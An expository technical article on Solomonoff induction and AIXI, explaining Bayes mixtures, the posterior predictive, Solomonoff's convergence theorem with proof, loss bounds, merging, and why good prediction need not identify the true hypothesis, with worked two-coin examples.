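# Solomonoff induction and AIXI: predicting well without identifying the true model

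## Posterior and posterior predictive in sequence prediction

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a theoretical method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. It combines Bayesian statistics with the theory of computation. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter later built on it to define AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses such predictions to choose its actions. No computer can run either of them exactly, but researchers treat them as ideals against which to compare practical methods.

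Solomonoff induction and AIXI are both Bayesian. A Bayesian starts with a set of hypotheses about where the data come from and a degree of belief in each, and revises those beliefs as data arrive. The revised beliefs, called the posterior, determine a probability distribution for the next observation, called the posterior predictive distribution ("the predictive" for short). *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) notes that accounts of the Bayesian method often cover only the prior and the posterior, although the predictive is itself a rule for learning about future events. The main guarantees for Solomonoff induction and AIXI concern the predictive, which can become accurate while the posterior still leaves open which hypothesis is true. This raises the question of what a forecaster loses, if anything, by using only the predictive.

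### The forecasting task

A source emits symbols one at a time, for instance 1 for a rainy day and 0 for a dry one. Before each symbol appears, the forecaster states a probability for each value it could take. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that other inductive problems reduce to this task. For example, sorting photographs into classes amounts to continuing a sequence of photographs and labels in which the last label is missing.

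A hypothesis, written ν, is a rule that assigns a probability to every finite sequence of observations. One example is "each toss independently shows 1 with probability 3/4". Another is "the source emits the binary digits of π", which assigns probability 1 to every prefix of those digits and 0 to every other sequence. The true hypothesis is written μ. The problem is realizable when μ is among the forecaster's hypotheses.

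Each hypothesis has a prior weight w(ν), the belief in it before any data. The Bayes mixture ξ is the average of all the hypotheses' probabilities, weighted by the prior. For a sequence x,

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses. This is the probability that a forecaster who is unsure of the source should give to x. After x has appeared, Bayes' rule turns the prior weight of each hypothesis into its posterior weight:

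w(ν | x) = w(ν) · ν(x) / ξ(x).

A hypothesis gains weight if it assigned the data a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it assigned a lower one.

The predictive for a next symbol a can now take either of two forms. One is an average of what each hypothesis predicts, with the posterior weights as the weights:

ξ(a | x) = Σ w(ν | x) · ν(a | x).

Here ν(a | x) is ν(xa)/ν(x), the probability of a under ν once x has appeared, and xa is the sequence x with a added at the end. The other form is a ratio:

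ξ(a | x) = ξ(xa) / ξ(x).

The posterior-weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions equals the ratio ξ(xa)/ξ(x) because ν(x) cancels. Multiplying the posterior weight w(ν)ν(x)/ξ(x) by the prediction ν(xa)/ν(x) leaves w(ν)ν(xa)/ξ(x), and these terms sum to ξ(xa)/ξ(x). Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives both forms, and treats the hypotheses in the average as a pool of forecasters whose forecasts the mixture combines. No individual hypothesis appears in the ratio, so someone with a table of ξ could make the same forecasts without knowing which hypotheses were used to construct it.

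### Two coins

Suppose someone picks one of two coins, each with probability 1/2, and tosses it repeatedly out of sight, calling out the results. One coin shows 1 with chance 1/4 and the other with chance 3/4. (*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) uses a similar pair, with chances 1/3 and 2/3.) The first three results are 1, 1, 0.

The 1/4 coin gives this sequence probability 1/4 · 1/4 · 3/4 = 3/64, and the 3/4 coin gives it 3/4 · 3/4 · 1/4 = 9/64. With equal priors the mixture is halfway between, at 6/64 or 3/32. The posterior weights are therefore 1/4 for the 1/4 coin and 3/4 for the 3/4 coin. (That the weights match the chances is an accident of these data.) By the averaged form, the predictive for another 1 is

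1/4 · 1/4 + 3/4 · 3/4 = 10/16 = 0.625.

To calculate the prediction as a ratio, the forecaster needs the mixture's probability for 1, 1, 0, 1. The two coins give that sequence probabilities of 3/256 and 27/256, which average to 15/256. Dividing by the mixture's probability for 1, 1, 0, which is 3/32 or 24/256, gives 15/24, or 0.625 again.

Neither coin has a chance of 0.625. The predictive is a correct statement of the forecaster's uncertainty, but it does not describe either of the things that could be producing the tosses. The whole run looks like this:

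| Results so far | Posterior weight of the 3/4 coin | Predictive for 1 | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.625 | not yet known |

A common score for such forecasts is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, the losses in the three rounds are 1, 0.68 and 1.74 bits, and their total, about 3.42 bits, is minus the logarithm of 3/32. In general, the probabilities given to successive results multiply to the probability of the whole sequence, so a forecaster's total log loss depends only on ξ(x).

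### Judging the forecasts and not the model

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, gave the name "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential", to an approach to statistics that treats this task as basic. The approach evaluates a forecaster by comparing the successive probability forecasts with the outcomes, without considering the forecaster's model. The task is to forecast each symbol from the ones before it and be judged only on those forecasts. It has no standard name, but we can call it "the prequential problem".

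Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, state the central rule, the weak prequential principle, that any test of how well a forecaster agrees with nature should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed. It should not depend on what the forecaster would have said after different data. Suppose that, of the two coins, the 3/4 coin is in use. Before the first toss, the mixture gives every later toss a probability of 1/2 of showing 1. A judge who broke this rule by comparing the long-run frequency of ones, about 3/4, with that 1/2 would fail the forecaster. But the forecasts issued before each toss climb towards 3/4 as evidence for that coin builds up, so on average they match the outcomes.

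In the slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid calls this a black-box view, concerned with how well forecasts perform and not with whether the underlying theory is true. He gives an example in which the forecasts are good although the fitted model is wrong. A series of measurements follows a normal distribution, with the same mean and variance throughout and the same correlation between every pair. Such measurements could come from an instrument that acquires a random error once, at the factory, and adds it to every reading. A statistician fits the model by maximum likelihood (choosing the parameter values that make the data most probable). The estimated correlation is always zero, the estimated variance is too small, and the estimated mean absorbs the factory error. The estimates stay wrong however long the series runs, because readings from a single instrument can't separate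 the factory error from the mean. The forecasts still come close to the right ones, because the next reading carries the same factory error as all the others.

*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) points out that forecasts can be well calibrated without coming from a coherent joint distribution, which is a single consistent assignment of probabilities to whole sequences. A good record therefore doesn't show that a forecaster has such a distribution, and a weather forecaster who picks a figure by feel each morning may have none. Dawid and Vovk show that a rule giving a forecast for every possible past is equivalent to a joint distribution, so any forecaster with such a rule has one, including the Bayes mixture.

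Hutter uses Dawid's term for his own setting. He writes that the forecaster computes the probability of the next symbol directly, "without the intermediate step of identifying" a true, good, causal or useful model. A Bayesian forecaster still needs a set of hypotheses and a prior to define ξ, but does not have to decide between the hypotheses.

### The universal mixture M

Two coins make a very small set of hypotheses. Solomonoff's proposal was to use the largest set that the theory of computation allows.

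A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer program, and a universal Turing machine can run any such program given its code as input. The universal machine used here reads its input bit by bit and writes its output as it goes, without erasing any of it. The universal mixture M gives each sequence x the probability that the machine's output begins with x when its input bits are fair coin flips. A particular 20-bit program turns up with probability 2^(−20), or about one in a million, so sequences with short programs get high probability.

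A program can print 1, 1, 0 and then run forever without printing anything more. Such a program adds to M(110) but not to M(1100) or M(1101), so the probabilities of the two continuations add up to less than the probability of 110. A probability assignment that may fall short in this way is called a semimeasure. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* likens the missing probability to the chance that the universe ends at that moment. Sterkenburg is not persuaded by such interpretations and regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device that makes the construction possible.

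M is also a Bayes mixture, although its definition mentions no hypotheses. It equals a weighted average, with positive weights, over all semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. Such a program prints estimates that never decrease and that converge to the right value, but it need not give a bound on their error. A common choice of weights uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a fixed universal machine. For example, K is low for a string of a million ones, while a string of a million random bits almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The prior weight of a hypothesis ν is then 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit of description halves it. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant that is the same for all objects.

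Forecasting with M works just as it does with the coins: the predictive for a is M(xa)/M(x).

### What the predictive leaves out, and what makes it easier

A model's ontology is the entities and structure that exist if the model is true. In the coin example, it includes two coins, a choice between them before the first toss, and the fact that the same coin is used for every toss. It does not include the probabilities the model gives to observations, such as 3/32 for the sequence 1, 1, 0. Some statisticians have thought that little is lost without the ontology. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) quotes Seymour Geisser, who held that predicting observable things matters much more than estimating parameters, which he called "artificial constructs".

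Whether the posterior predictive is easier to use than the posterior depends on the use: computing it, proving things about it, or acting on it.

The predictive is not always easier to compute than the posterior. Calculating exact posterior weights by Bayes' rule requires a sum over all the hypotheses, because every weight has ξ(x) in its denominator. Sometimes the predictive allows a shortcut. With the two coins, if the results so far contain d more ones than zeros, the predictive for 1 is (1 + 3^(d+1)) / (4 + 4 · 3^d), and someone could apply this formula without knowing about the coins. (After 1, 1, 0, d is 1 and the formula gives 10/16.) M allows no such shortcut, because no program can compute either its posterior weights or its predictive exactly. A program can approximate M(xa) and M(x) from below, but the ratio of the two estimates may move up or down as they rise. Sterkenburg notes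 that the approximations to M's predictions converge, but that a later one need not be better than an earlier one.

The predictive has its clearest advantage in what can be proved about it. Solomonoff showed in 1978 that the predictions of M converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. No equally general theorem covers identification, where the posterior concentrates on the true hypothesis. To see why, suppose instead that both coins in the example have a 3/4 chance of showing 1, and that one is silver and the other copper. The two hypotheses are then observationally equivalent, meaning that they give the same probabilities to all the observations in question. Their posterior weights stay at 1/2 forever, while the predictive is exactly right from the first toss.

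The predictive is enough for choosing an act whenever the loss depends only on the act and the next observation. Hutter's rule is to take the act with the lowest expected loss under the predictive, and AIXI extends the idea to whole courses of action. Suppose that, after 1, 1, 0, a gambler loses 1 by calling "1" when 0 comes up, and 0.5 by calling "0" when 1 comes up, with no loss for a correct call. The expected losses are 0.375 for calling "1" and 0.3125 for calling "0", so the gambler should call "0" even though 1 is more likely. The gambler doesn't need to know which coin is in play. To bet on the coin itself, the gambler would need the posterior weights of 1/4 and 3/4, because 0.625 is not the probability of either coin. If that bet is settled by turning the coin over and reading a label, the label is another observation, and a predictive could cover it if it came from hypotheses about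 labels as well as tosses.

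## Solomonoff's theorem on convergence without identification

Solomonoff's 1978 theorem puts a finite limit on the total error of M's predictions over all time if a computable process generates the data. For the proof to work, the prior only has to give the true hypothesis a positive weight.

### The theorem

Suppose the symbols come from a computable source μ. At step t the forecaster has seen the first t − 1 symbols, written x_<t, and gives each possible next symbol a the probability M(a | x_<t). Someone who knew the source would give it μ(a | x_<t). The squared error at step t is the square of the difference between these two numbers, added up over the possible symbols. The theorem states that

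Σ_t E[ Σ_a ( M(a | x_<t) − μ(a | x_<t) )² ] ≤ ln(1/w(μ)).

Here E is the average over the sequences that μ could produce, weighted by their probabilities, and w(μ) is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Under the prior w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), the right-hand side is K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.69 K(μ). *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) gives the bound as K(μ) ln 2 + O(1), where the constant O(1) covers the other ways of defining M. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) gives Solomonoff's own version, which is for sequences of 0s and 1s. That version counts the error on only one of the two symbols, so its bound is half as large.

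A sum of infinitely many non-negative terms is finite only if its terms go to zero. The expected squared error therefore goes to zero, and with probability one the squared error in the actual run does too.

In the two-coin example from the previous section, if the 3/4 coin is in use, its prior weight of 1/2 limits the total expected squared error to ln 2, about 0.693. The expected squared error is 0.125 at the first toss, 0.094 at the second and 0.075 at the third. The total over all tosses is about 0.654, close to the limit.

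### The proof

The first step is to compare M with μ. For any sequence x, M(x) is the sum of w(ν) · ν(x) over all hypotheses, and μ is one of them. No term is negative, so dropping every term except the one for μ can only make the sum smaller:

M(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x).

This property is called dominance. In the coin example, the mixture gives 1, 1, 0 a probability of 6/64, more than half of the 9/64 that the 3/4 coin gives it.

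Next, the squared error at each step is at most the relative entropy at that step,

d_t = Σ_a μ(a | x_<t) · ln( μ(a | x_<t) / M(a | x_<t) ).

Relative entropy is the extra log loss, in natural logarithms, that someone forecasting with M should expect compared with someone who knows μ. For two symbols a little calculus proves the inequality. Let y be the true probability of a 1 and z the forecast, so that the squared error is 2(y − z)². Take the relative entropy minus the squared error, and let z vary while y stays fixed. This quantity is zero when z = y, and its derivative is

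(z − y) · ( 1/(z(1 − z)) − 4 ).

Since z(1 − z) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The quantity therefore falls to zero at z = y and rises after that, so it is never negative. After 1, 1, 0, for example, the squared error is 0.031 and the relative entropy is 0.035. Hutter uses the same inequality for any finite set of symbols in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. Hutter (2006) notes in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that it also holds for semimeasures, which is necessary because M is a semimeasure.

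The last step adds up the relative entropies. Because the probabilities of successive symbols multiply (the chain rule), the logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) for the first n symbols is the sum of the logarithms for the single steps, and on average

E[d_1] + … + E[d_n] = E[ ln( μ(x)/M(x) ) ].

By dominance, μ(x)/M(x) is at most 1/w(μ) on every sequence, so the average of its logarithm is at most ln(1/w(μ)). That limit is the same for every n, so it also holds for the infinite sum. (If M gives the empty sequence a probability below one, the left-hand side is slightly smaller and the limit still holds.)

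### One prior weight and no posterior

The proof uses a single number from the prior, w(μ), and doesn't use the posterior. The natural explanation of why M learns does use the posterior. Hypotheses that fit the data badly lose weight, so the hypotheses that agree with μ end up with nearly all of it, and their average prediction becomes right. Hutter gives this argument but calls it non-rigorous, and remarks that for almost all of his results dominance "is all we need". Even the informal argument concerns the combined weight of all the hypotheses that agree with μ, and doesn't require μ itself to gain any.

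In *Universal Learning Theory*, Hutter says that the posterior may not concentrate on the true hypothesis if other hypotheses can't be distinguished from it even in the long run. He adds that predictions, decisions and actions can be good even when identification fails, and generally are in universal learning. The silver and copper coins are the simplest example of this.

Identification can also come extremely late when the hypotheses do differ. Suppose hypothesis A is that the source emits 1 forever, and hypothesis B is that it emits 1 for the first 10^100 steps and 0 after that. The forecaster considers only these two and starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of A, but B is true. Both hypotheses give probability 1 to each of the first 10^100 symbols, so the posterior odds stay at 1,000 to 1 against B, and every prediction is exactly right. At the next step the source emits 0, to which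 the forecaster gave a probability of 1/1,001, and the squared error is about 2. The posterior then moves entirely to B, and the forecaster makes no further errors. The total error is well below the theorem's limit of ln 1,001, or about 6.9.

### How many errors, and when

If the shortest program for μ is 100 bits long, the limit on the total expected squared error is 100 ln 2, or 69.3. The expected squared error can therefore exceed 0.01 on at most 6,931 steps. (With two symbols, a squared error of 0.01 means that the forecast is off by about 7 percentage points.)

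A single run could have more such steps, because the theorem bounds an average. The basic result implies only that the chance of more than about 69,300 of them is at most one in ten. Hutter and Muchnik prove a sharper bound, which makes large overruns very unlikely. It uses a different measure of error, the Hellinger distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. For a 100-bit source, the chance that this distance reaches 0.01 on 7,392 or more steps is at most one in ten.

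Suppose a source is deterministic, meaning it can produce only one sequence, and the forecaster always guesses the symbol with the highest probability under M. When a guess is wrong, the right symbol had a probability of at most 1/2, so M's probability for the sequence so far at least halves. By dominance, that probability can never fall below w(μ), which is 2^(−100) for a 100-bit source, so the forecaster makes at most 100 wrong guesses. Hutter shows that for some sets of hypotheses no method could guarantee fewer. One such set contains every string of 100 bits, each followed by 0s forever. The forecaster then has to learn 100 bits, none of which can be inferred from the bits before it.

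The theorem limits only the sum of the errors, not when they come. In the example of A and B, the one large error came after 10^100 perfect predictions, but it could have come at step 2 without changing the total. A large error can come this late even when K(μ) is low, since "emit 1 for 10^100 steps and then 0" has quite a short program. A forecaster also can't work out how much error is still to come, because that would require knowing μ. Hutter accepts that in general there is no way to determine when the errors occur.

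The limit also depends on the choice of universal machine. If a different machine makes the shortest program for μ 1,000 bits longer, the limit rises from 69.3 to 762, and the 6,931 steps become about 76,200. The limit is still finite, so the predictions converge on either machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that they converge even for terrible choices of machine. The choice matters a great deal for short sequences, and Hutter concedes that predictions can be arbitrary when the data are shorter than a typical compiler. He suggests putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the data, so that M predicts the continuation of a long sequence.

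A fixed limit also requires the true hypothesis to have positive weight of its own. If the hypotheses are coins with every possible chance of heads between 0 and 1, and the prior is spread evenly over them, no individual coin has positive weight. Under some regularity conditions, Hutter gives a limit for such cases that grows with the number of observations n, by about half of ln n for each unknown parameter. The average error per step still goes to zero. Solomonoff's prior keeps the limit fixed for any coin whose chance of heads a program can compute, because each of these coins has positive weight.

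### Losses from acting on the predictive

Forecasts usually serve some decision. Hutter uses the example of someone who has to choose each day between an umbrella and sunglasses. The losses are:

| | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Sunglasses | 0.0 | 1.0 |

By the rule of least expected loss, the person should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 1/8. The choice has no effect on the weather. In general, suppose that every loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the acts don't influence the observations. Let L be the total expected loss of someone who knows μ and follows the same rule, and let D be the total relative entropy, which is at most K(μ) ln 2. The extra loss from using M instead of μ is then at most

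2D + 2√(L · D).

With a 100-bit source, if someone who knows μ loses 10,000 in total, the user of M loses at most about 1,800 more, or 18 per cent. If the person who knows μ loses a million, the extra loss is at most about 16,800, or 1.7 per cent. The ratio of the two losses approaches 1 as they grow. If the total loss of someone who knows μ stays finite over infinite time, the total loss of the user of M does too. Hutter adds that any rule with a smaller loss than M's in one environment must have a larger loss in another.

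The acts need not converge. If the true chance of rain is exactly 1/8, M's forecasts may keep moving slightly above and below it, and the forecaster will keep switching between umbrella and sunglasses. But at that chance both have an expected loss of 0.125, so switching does not increase the expected loss. More generally, a nearly correct forecast can lead to a wrong choice only when the two options are almost equally good.

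The restriction to losses between 0 and 1 matters because M can misjudge rare events by a very large factor. Hutter and Muchnik describe a source that emits 0 almost always and has a chance of 1/(2n³) of emitting 1 at step n. With probability 0.45 no 1 ever appears. In such a run, M's probability for a 1 at step n shrinks no faster than 1/n², up to a constant factor, while the true probability shrinks like 1/n³. The difference between the two goes to zero, as the theorem requires, but M's figure divided by the true one grows without limit. If the loss from an unexpected 1 also grew quickly enough with n, a forecaster using M would pay far too much for insurance against it. (For the symbols that actually appear, the ratio of M's probability to the true one does converge to 1, with probability one.)

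### Forecasts of the whole future

Solomonoff's theorem is about predicting the next symbol. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had already proved a result about the entire future in 1962. Their theorem compares the true distribution with a forecaster's and requires absolute continuity, which means that any event with positive probability under the true distribution also has positive probability under the forecaster's. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states that, under this condition, the two distributions over the whole future path merge in total variation with probability one as the data accumulate. This means that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event goes to zero, including events such as "the next thousand symbols are all 1" or "1 makes up three quarters of the symbols in the long run".

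An event with probability p under μ has probability at least w(μ) · p under a Bayes mixture, so the mixture dominates μ and meets the condition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* derives the corresponding result for Solomonoff induction, which is that M merges with every computable source with probability one.

Merging is stronger than next-symbol convergence. Suppose a forecaster predicts the tosses of a fair coin, giving 1 a probability of 1/2 + 1/(2√(t + 1)) at toss t. The error in the next forecast shrinks to zero, but the squared errors add up to infinity. For some events in the infinite future, the forecaster's probability stays at 1 while the true probability is 0, so the forecaster never merges with the truth. Dominance rules out this failure for M.

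Blackwell and Dubins give no rate of merging, however. In the example of A and B, merging happens only after the first 0. For 10^100 steps before that, the forecaster predicts each next symbol perfectly but gives a probability of 1,000/1,001 to the event that the 1s never stop, when the true probability is zero.

Merging settles some questions that seem to be about the posterior. With the 1/4 and 3/4 coins, the forecaster becomes nearly certain that the long-run frequency of 1s is 3/4, and therefore nearly certain which coin it is. Merging can't settle whether a coin is silver or copper, because no future toss depends on the metal. If one forecaster starts at 9 to 1 for silver and another at 9 to 1 for copper, they give the same probability to every possible sequence of future tosses from the start, but they disagree about the metal forever.

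### Random sequences on which the predictions fail

A result that holds with probability one can have exceptions with total probability zero. For example, a fair coin could in principle show 1 forever. M would then come to predict 1 with near certainty, while the true probability remained 1/2. M's prediction seems reasonable, because the sequence looks nothing like the tosses of a fair coin.

The standard way to exclude such sequences is to require Martin-Löf randomness. A sequence is Martin-Löf random with respect to μ if it passes every effective statistical test, such as whether its long-run frequency of 1s matches what μ implies. By an equivalent definition, due to Leonid Levin, it is random if M's probability for its first n symbols never exceeds μ's by more than some constant factor. Since M can define this kind of randomness, many researchers expected M's predictions to converge to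 μ's on every Martin-Löf random sequence, and one textbook included a supposed proof. Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability*, asked whether the textbook result was true. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) reports that the proof had a loophole that can't be repaired, because convergence can fail.

Hutter and Muchnik found the counterexample. The true source is a fair coin, and they build a sequence α one symbol at a time. At step n they write 0 if M gives the resulting sequence a probability of at most 2^(−n), which is the fair coin's probability for it, and otherwise they write 1. M's probability for α therefore never exceeds the fair coin's, so α is random by Levin's definition. They then construct a semimeasure ν that a program can approximate from below and that gives the next symbol of α a conditional probability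 of 1 whenever that symbol is a 0. A mixture of 8/9 ν and 1/9 M is still universal, meaning that it dominates every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. But wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, the new mixture gives that 0 a probability of at least 2/3 instead of the correct 1/2. This happens on a fixed fraction of all steps, so the predictions never converge.

This shows that some universal semimeasure fails, but leaves open whether a better choice would avoid the problem. *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves that every universal mixture M fails on some Martin-Löf random sequence α. This is partly because M is only a semimeasure. At the steps where α has a 0, M's probabilities for 0 and 1 sum to less than one, and the gap doesn't shrink to zero. The paper also proves the harder result that M's probability for the symbol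 that appears doesn't converge to 1/2. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends these failures from the fair coin to other computable sources that satisfy a boundedness condition.

These results should not be overstated, for two reasons. First, such sequences have a total probability of zero, and α is a very special one, since computing it would require a solution to the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). Lattimore and Hutter report that every universal semimeasure does converge on the "2-random" sequences, which pass even the tests that use such a solution. Second, on any Martin-Löf random sequence, dominance and Levin's definition together keep M's total log loss within a constant of the loss of someone who knows μ. When the new mixture gains an advantage by giving too much probability to the 0s of α, it must lose that advantage on other steps.

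A forecaster that isn't universal can converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik construct a semimeasure W whose predictions converge to those of any computable measure μ on every sequence that is random with respect to μ. W isn't universal because it doesn't dominate every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, and its rate of convergence is unknown.

### Sources outside the set of hypotheses

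The theorem also requires the problem to be realizable, meaning that μ is among the hypotheses. Otherwise μ has no prior weight, and the right-hand side of the theorem is undefined. Hutter considers this a weak requirement for M, arguing that the computable distributions include all of today's valid theories of physics. A source that always emits the symbol to which M assigns the lower probability would make every one of M's predictions wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no program can compute such a source.

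The proof relies on dominance, which can hold even for a source that isn't on the list. Hutter gives two cases. One is a source that is itself a mixture of hypotheses on the list. For instance, someone might choose the 3/4 coin with probability 0.9 and the 1/4 coin with probability 0.1, while the forecaster thinks the two are equally likely. The forecaster's mixture dominates this source with a weight of 5/9, so the total expected squared error is at most ln(9/5), or 0.59. In the other case, the list contains a hypothesis so close to the true source that the total relative entropy between them, over all time, is at most a constant c. The bound on the error is then ln(1/w) + c, where w is the prior weight of the nearby hypothesis.

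Few misspecified models are that close to the truth. If the coin is fair and the forecaster considers only chances of 1/4 and 3/4, the relative entropy between the truth and either hypothesis grows by 0.14 with every toss, so the theorem gives no finite bound.

A sequence may also be predictable only in part. Suppose every second symbol is a copy of the one before it, and the remaining symbols follow no computable pattern. Half of this sequence is easy to predict, but the theorem doesn't apply because the whole sequence need not come from a computable source. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* listed as an open question whether Solomonoff's method would learn to predict the copied symbols. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, later work found that M itself fails to do so, but a normalized version of M, which rescales the probabilities so that they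 add up to one, succeeds.

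## One predictor, many sets of hypotheses

The bound in Solomonoff's theorem depends on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. A forecaster's predictions don't determine that weight, because different sets of hypotheses, with different weights, can average to the same mixture. Two forecasters can therefore make the same predictions on any data and still have different posteriors.

### A third hypothesis for the two coins

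We can add a third hypothesis to the earlier example of the 1/4 coin and the 3/4 coin. The even mixture of the two gives each sequence the average of the two coins' probabilities. It is a hypothesis like any other, since it assigns a probability to every finite sequence. It describes a source that picks one of the coins at random and then tosses that coin forever.

Suppose Ann gives the even mixture, the 1/4 coin and the 3/4 coin a prior weight of 1/3 each, while Ben gives them 0, 1/2 and 1/2. Ann's 1/3 on the even mixture amounts to an extra 1/6 on each coin, which brings each coin to 1/2. Her Bayes mixture is therefore the same as Ben's, and it gives 1, 1, 0 a probability of 6/64. The even mixture also gives that sequence 6/64, the 1/4 coin gives it 3/64 and the 3/4 coin 9/64. Bayes' rule then produces these weights:

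| | Even mixture | 1/4 coin | 3/4 coin | Predictive for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, before any tosses | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| Ann, after 1, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.625 |
| Ann, in the long run if the 3/4 coin is in use | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0.75 |
| Ben, before any tosses | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Ben, after 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.625 |
| Ben, in the long run if the 3/4 coin is in use | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

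After 1, 1, 0, Ann's predictive probability of a 1 is 1/3 · 0.625 + 1/6 · 0.25 + 1/2 · 0.75 = 0.625, the same as Ben's. If the 3/4 coin is in use, Ben eventually identifies it, but Ann never does because the even mixture keeps its weight of 1/3 whatever happens. Her predictions are no worse for this, since the even mixture's forecasts also approach 3/4.

The weight of the 3/4 coin doubles for both of them, from 1/3 to 2/3 for Ann and from 1/2 to 1 for Ben. By Bayes' rule, the weight grows by a factor of μ(x)/ξ(x), which depends on the true hypothesis and the mixture but not on how the forecaster divides the mixture into hypotheses. The theorem's limit on the total error does depend on the division. It is ln 3, or 1.10, with Ann's weights and ln 2, or 0.69, with Ben's, although both have the same expected error of 0.654. Ben's limit also holds for Ann, because she makes the same forecasts.

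Any prior that gives the even mixture weight a and each coin weight (1 − a)/2 leads to the same forecasts. When a is 1, the posterior never changes.

### Requirements that single out the coins

The forecasts do fix the weights if every hypothesis has to be a coin with its own constant chance of showing 1. This follows from a theorem Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s about exchangeable sequences, whose probabilities don't depend on the order of the results. As Fortini states it in slides on Bayesian statistics as a learning process, a sequence is exchangeable if and only if it behaves as though someone had drawn a distribution at random and then sampled from it independently each time. For coin tosses, the random distribution is a coin whose chance of showing 1 equals the long-run frequency of ones. Under Ann and Ben's forecasts, that frequency is 1/4 or 3/4, with probability 1/2 each,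 which gives Ben's weights. The restriction excludes Ann's even mixture because it isn't a coin with a constant chance.

Without such a restriction, a distribution generally has infinitely many descriptions in which nature first picks a component at random and then generates the data from it, as Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1997) point out in *Patterns, Types, and Bayesian Learning*. Their main example is a coin whose chance of heads nature draws uniformly between 0 and 1. In one description, the components are the possible coins. In another, the only component is the whole distribution. At the other extreme, each infinite sequence of heads and tails has its own component, which assigns that sequence probability 1.

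They propose two requirements that together select the coins. First, each component must follow a pattern, meaning that someone who knows the component wouldn't revise forecasts about the distant future after seeing early results. The whole distribution fails this requirement, because a long run of heads raises the probability of heads on all later tosses. Second, the components must be learnable, meaning that someone who only watches the results ends up forecasting as if they knew the component. The infinite sequences fail this requirement, because someone who knew the sequence would predict every toss perfectly, which someone who only watches can't learn to do. (The published version, *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning* (1999), pairs learnability with the requirement that components be "sufficient for prediction".) Ben's two coins meet both requirements, but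 Ann's set doesn't, because her even mixture follows no pattern.

Jackson and colleagues prove that a suitable set exists whenever the process is asymptotically mixing, which roughly means that after enough observation, new results barely change forecasts about the distant future. Any two suitable sets then agree about the distant future. The theorem does not select a natural set of hypotheses for M, because M is only a semimeasure and gives positive weight to sources that aren't asymptotically mixing, such as one that keeps bringing in new coins.

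The two requirements concern forecasts, so they don't rule out duplicates such as the silver and copper coins. Jackson and colleagues use a similar pair to show that good forecasts don't require identification, and they also show the reverse. Suppose the coin is fair and the hypotheses are all the infinite sequences, equally likely. After 20 tosses the observer has ruled out all but about one in a million of the sequences, and the posterior keeps closing in on the true one, but the next toss still has a probability of 1/2. (No individual sequence ever has positive weight in this example.)

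### M as one of its own hypotheses

M is in Ann's position. Its hypotheses are all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states that M is one of these. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, note that the same is true of every universal mixture whose weights a program can approximate from below.

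When the weighted average of the hypotheses equals M exactly, the posterior weight of M is

w(M | x) = w(M) · M(x) / M(x) = w(M).

No data can change this weight, so the weight of any other hypothesis can't exceed 1 − w(M). The posterior weight of μ therefore can't approach one, even if μ is a computable source that generates the data. (If the average equals M only up to a constant factor, the weight of M can change, but only within a fixed range above zero.) Other hypotheses can also keep their weight. For example, the list includes an average of μ and some false hypothesis. Data that refute the false hypothesis reduce the probability of this average only to about half of μ's, so its weight stays at a fixed ratio to that of μ.

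The weight of μ can't fade away either. To see this, let R(x) = M(x)/μ(x), so that the posterior weight of μ is w(μ)/R(x). If the sequence so far is x and the next symbol comes from μ, the expected value of R after that symbol is

Σ_a μ(a | x) · M(xa)/μ(xa) = Σ_a M(xa)/μ(x) ≤ M(x)/μ(x) = R(x),

where the sums run over the symbols that μ allows. The equality holds because μ(a | x) is μ(xa)/μ(x), and the inequality holds because M is a semimeasure.

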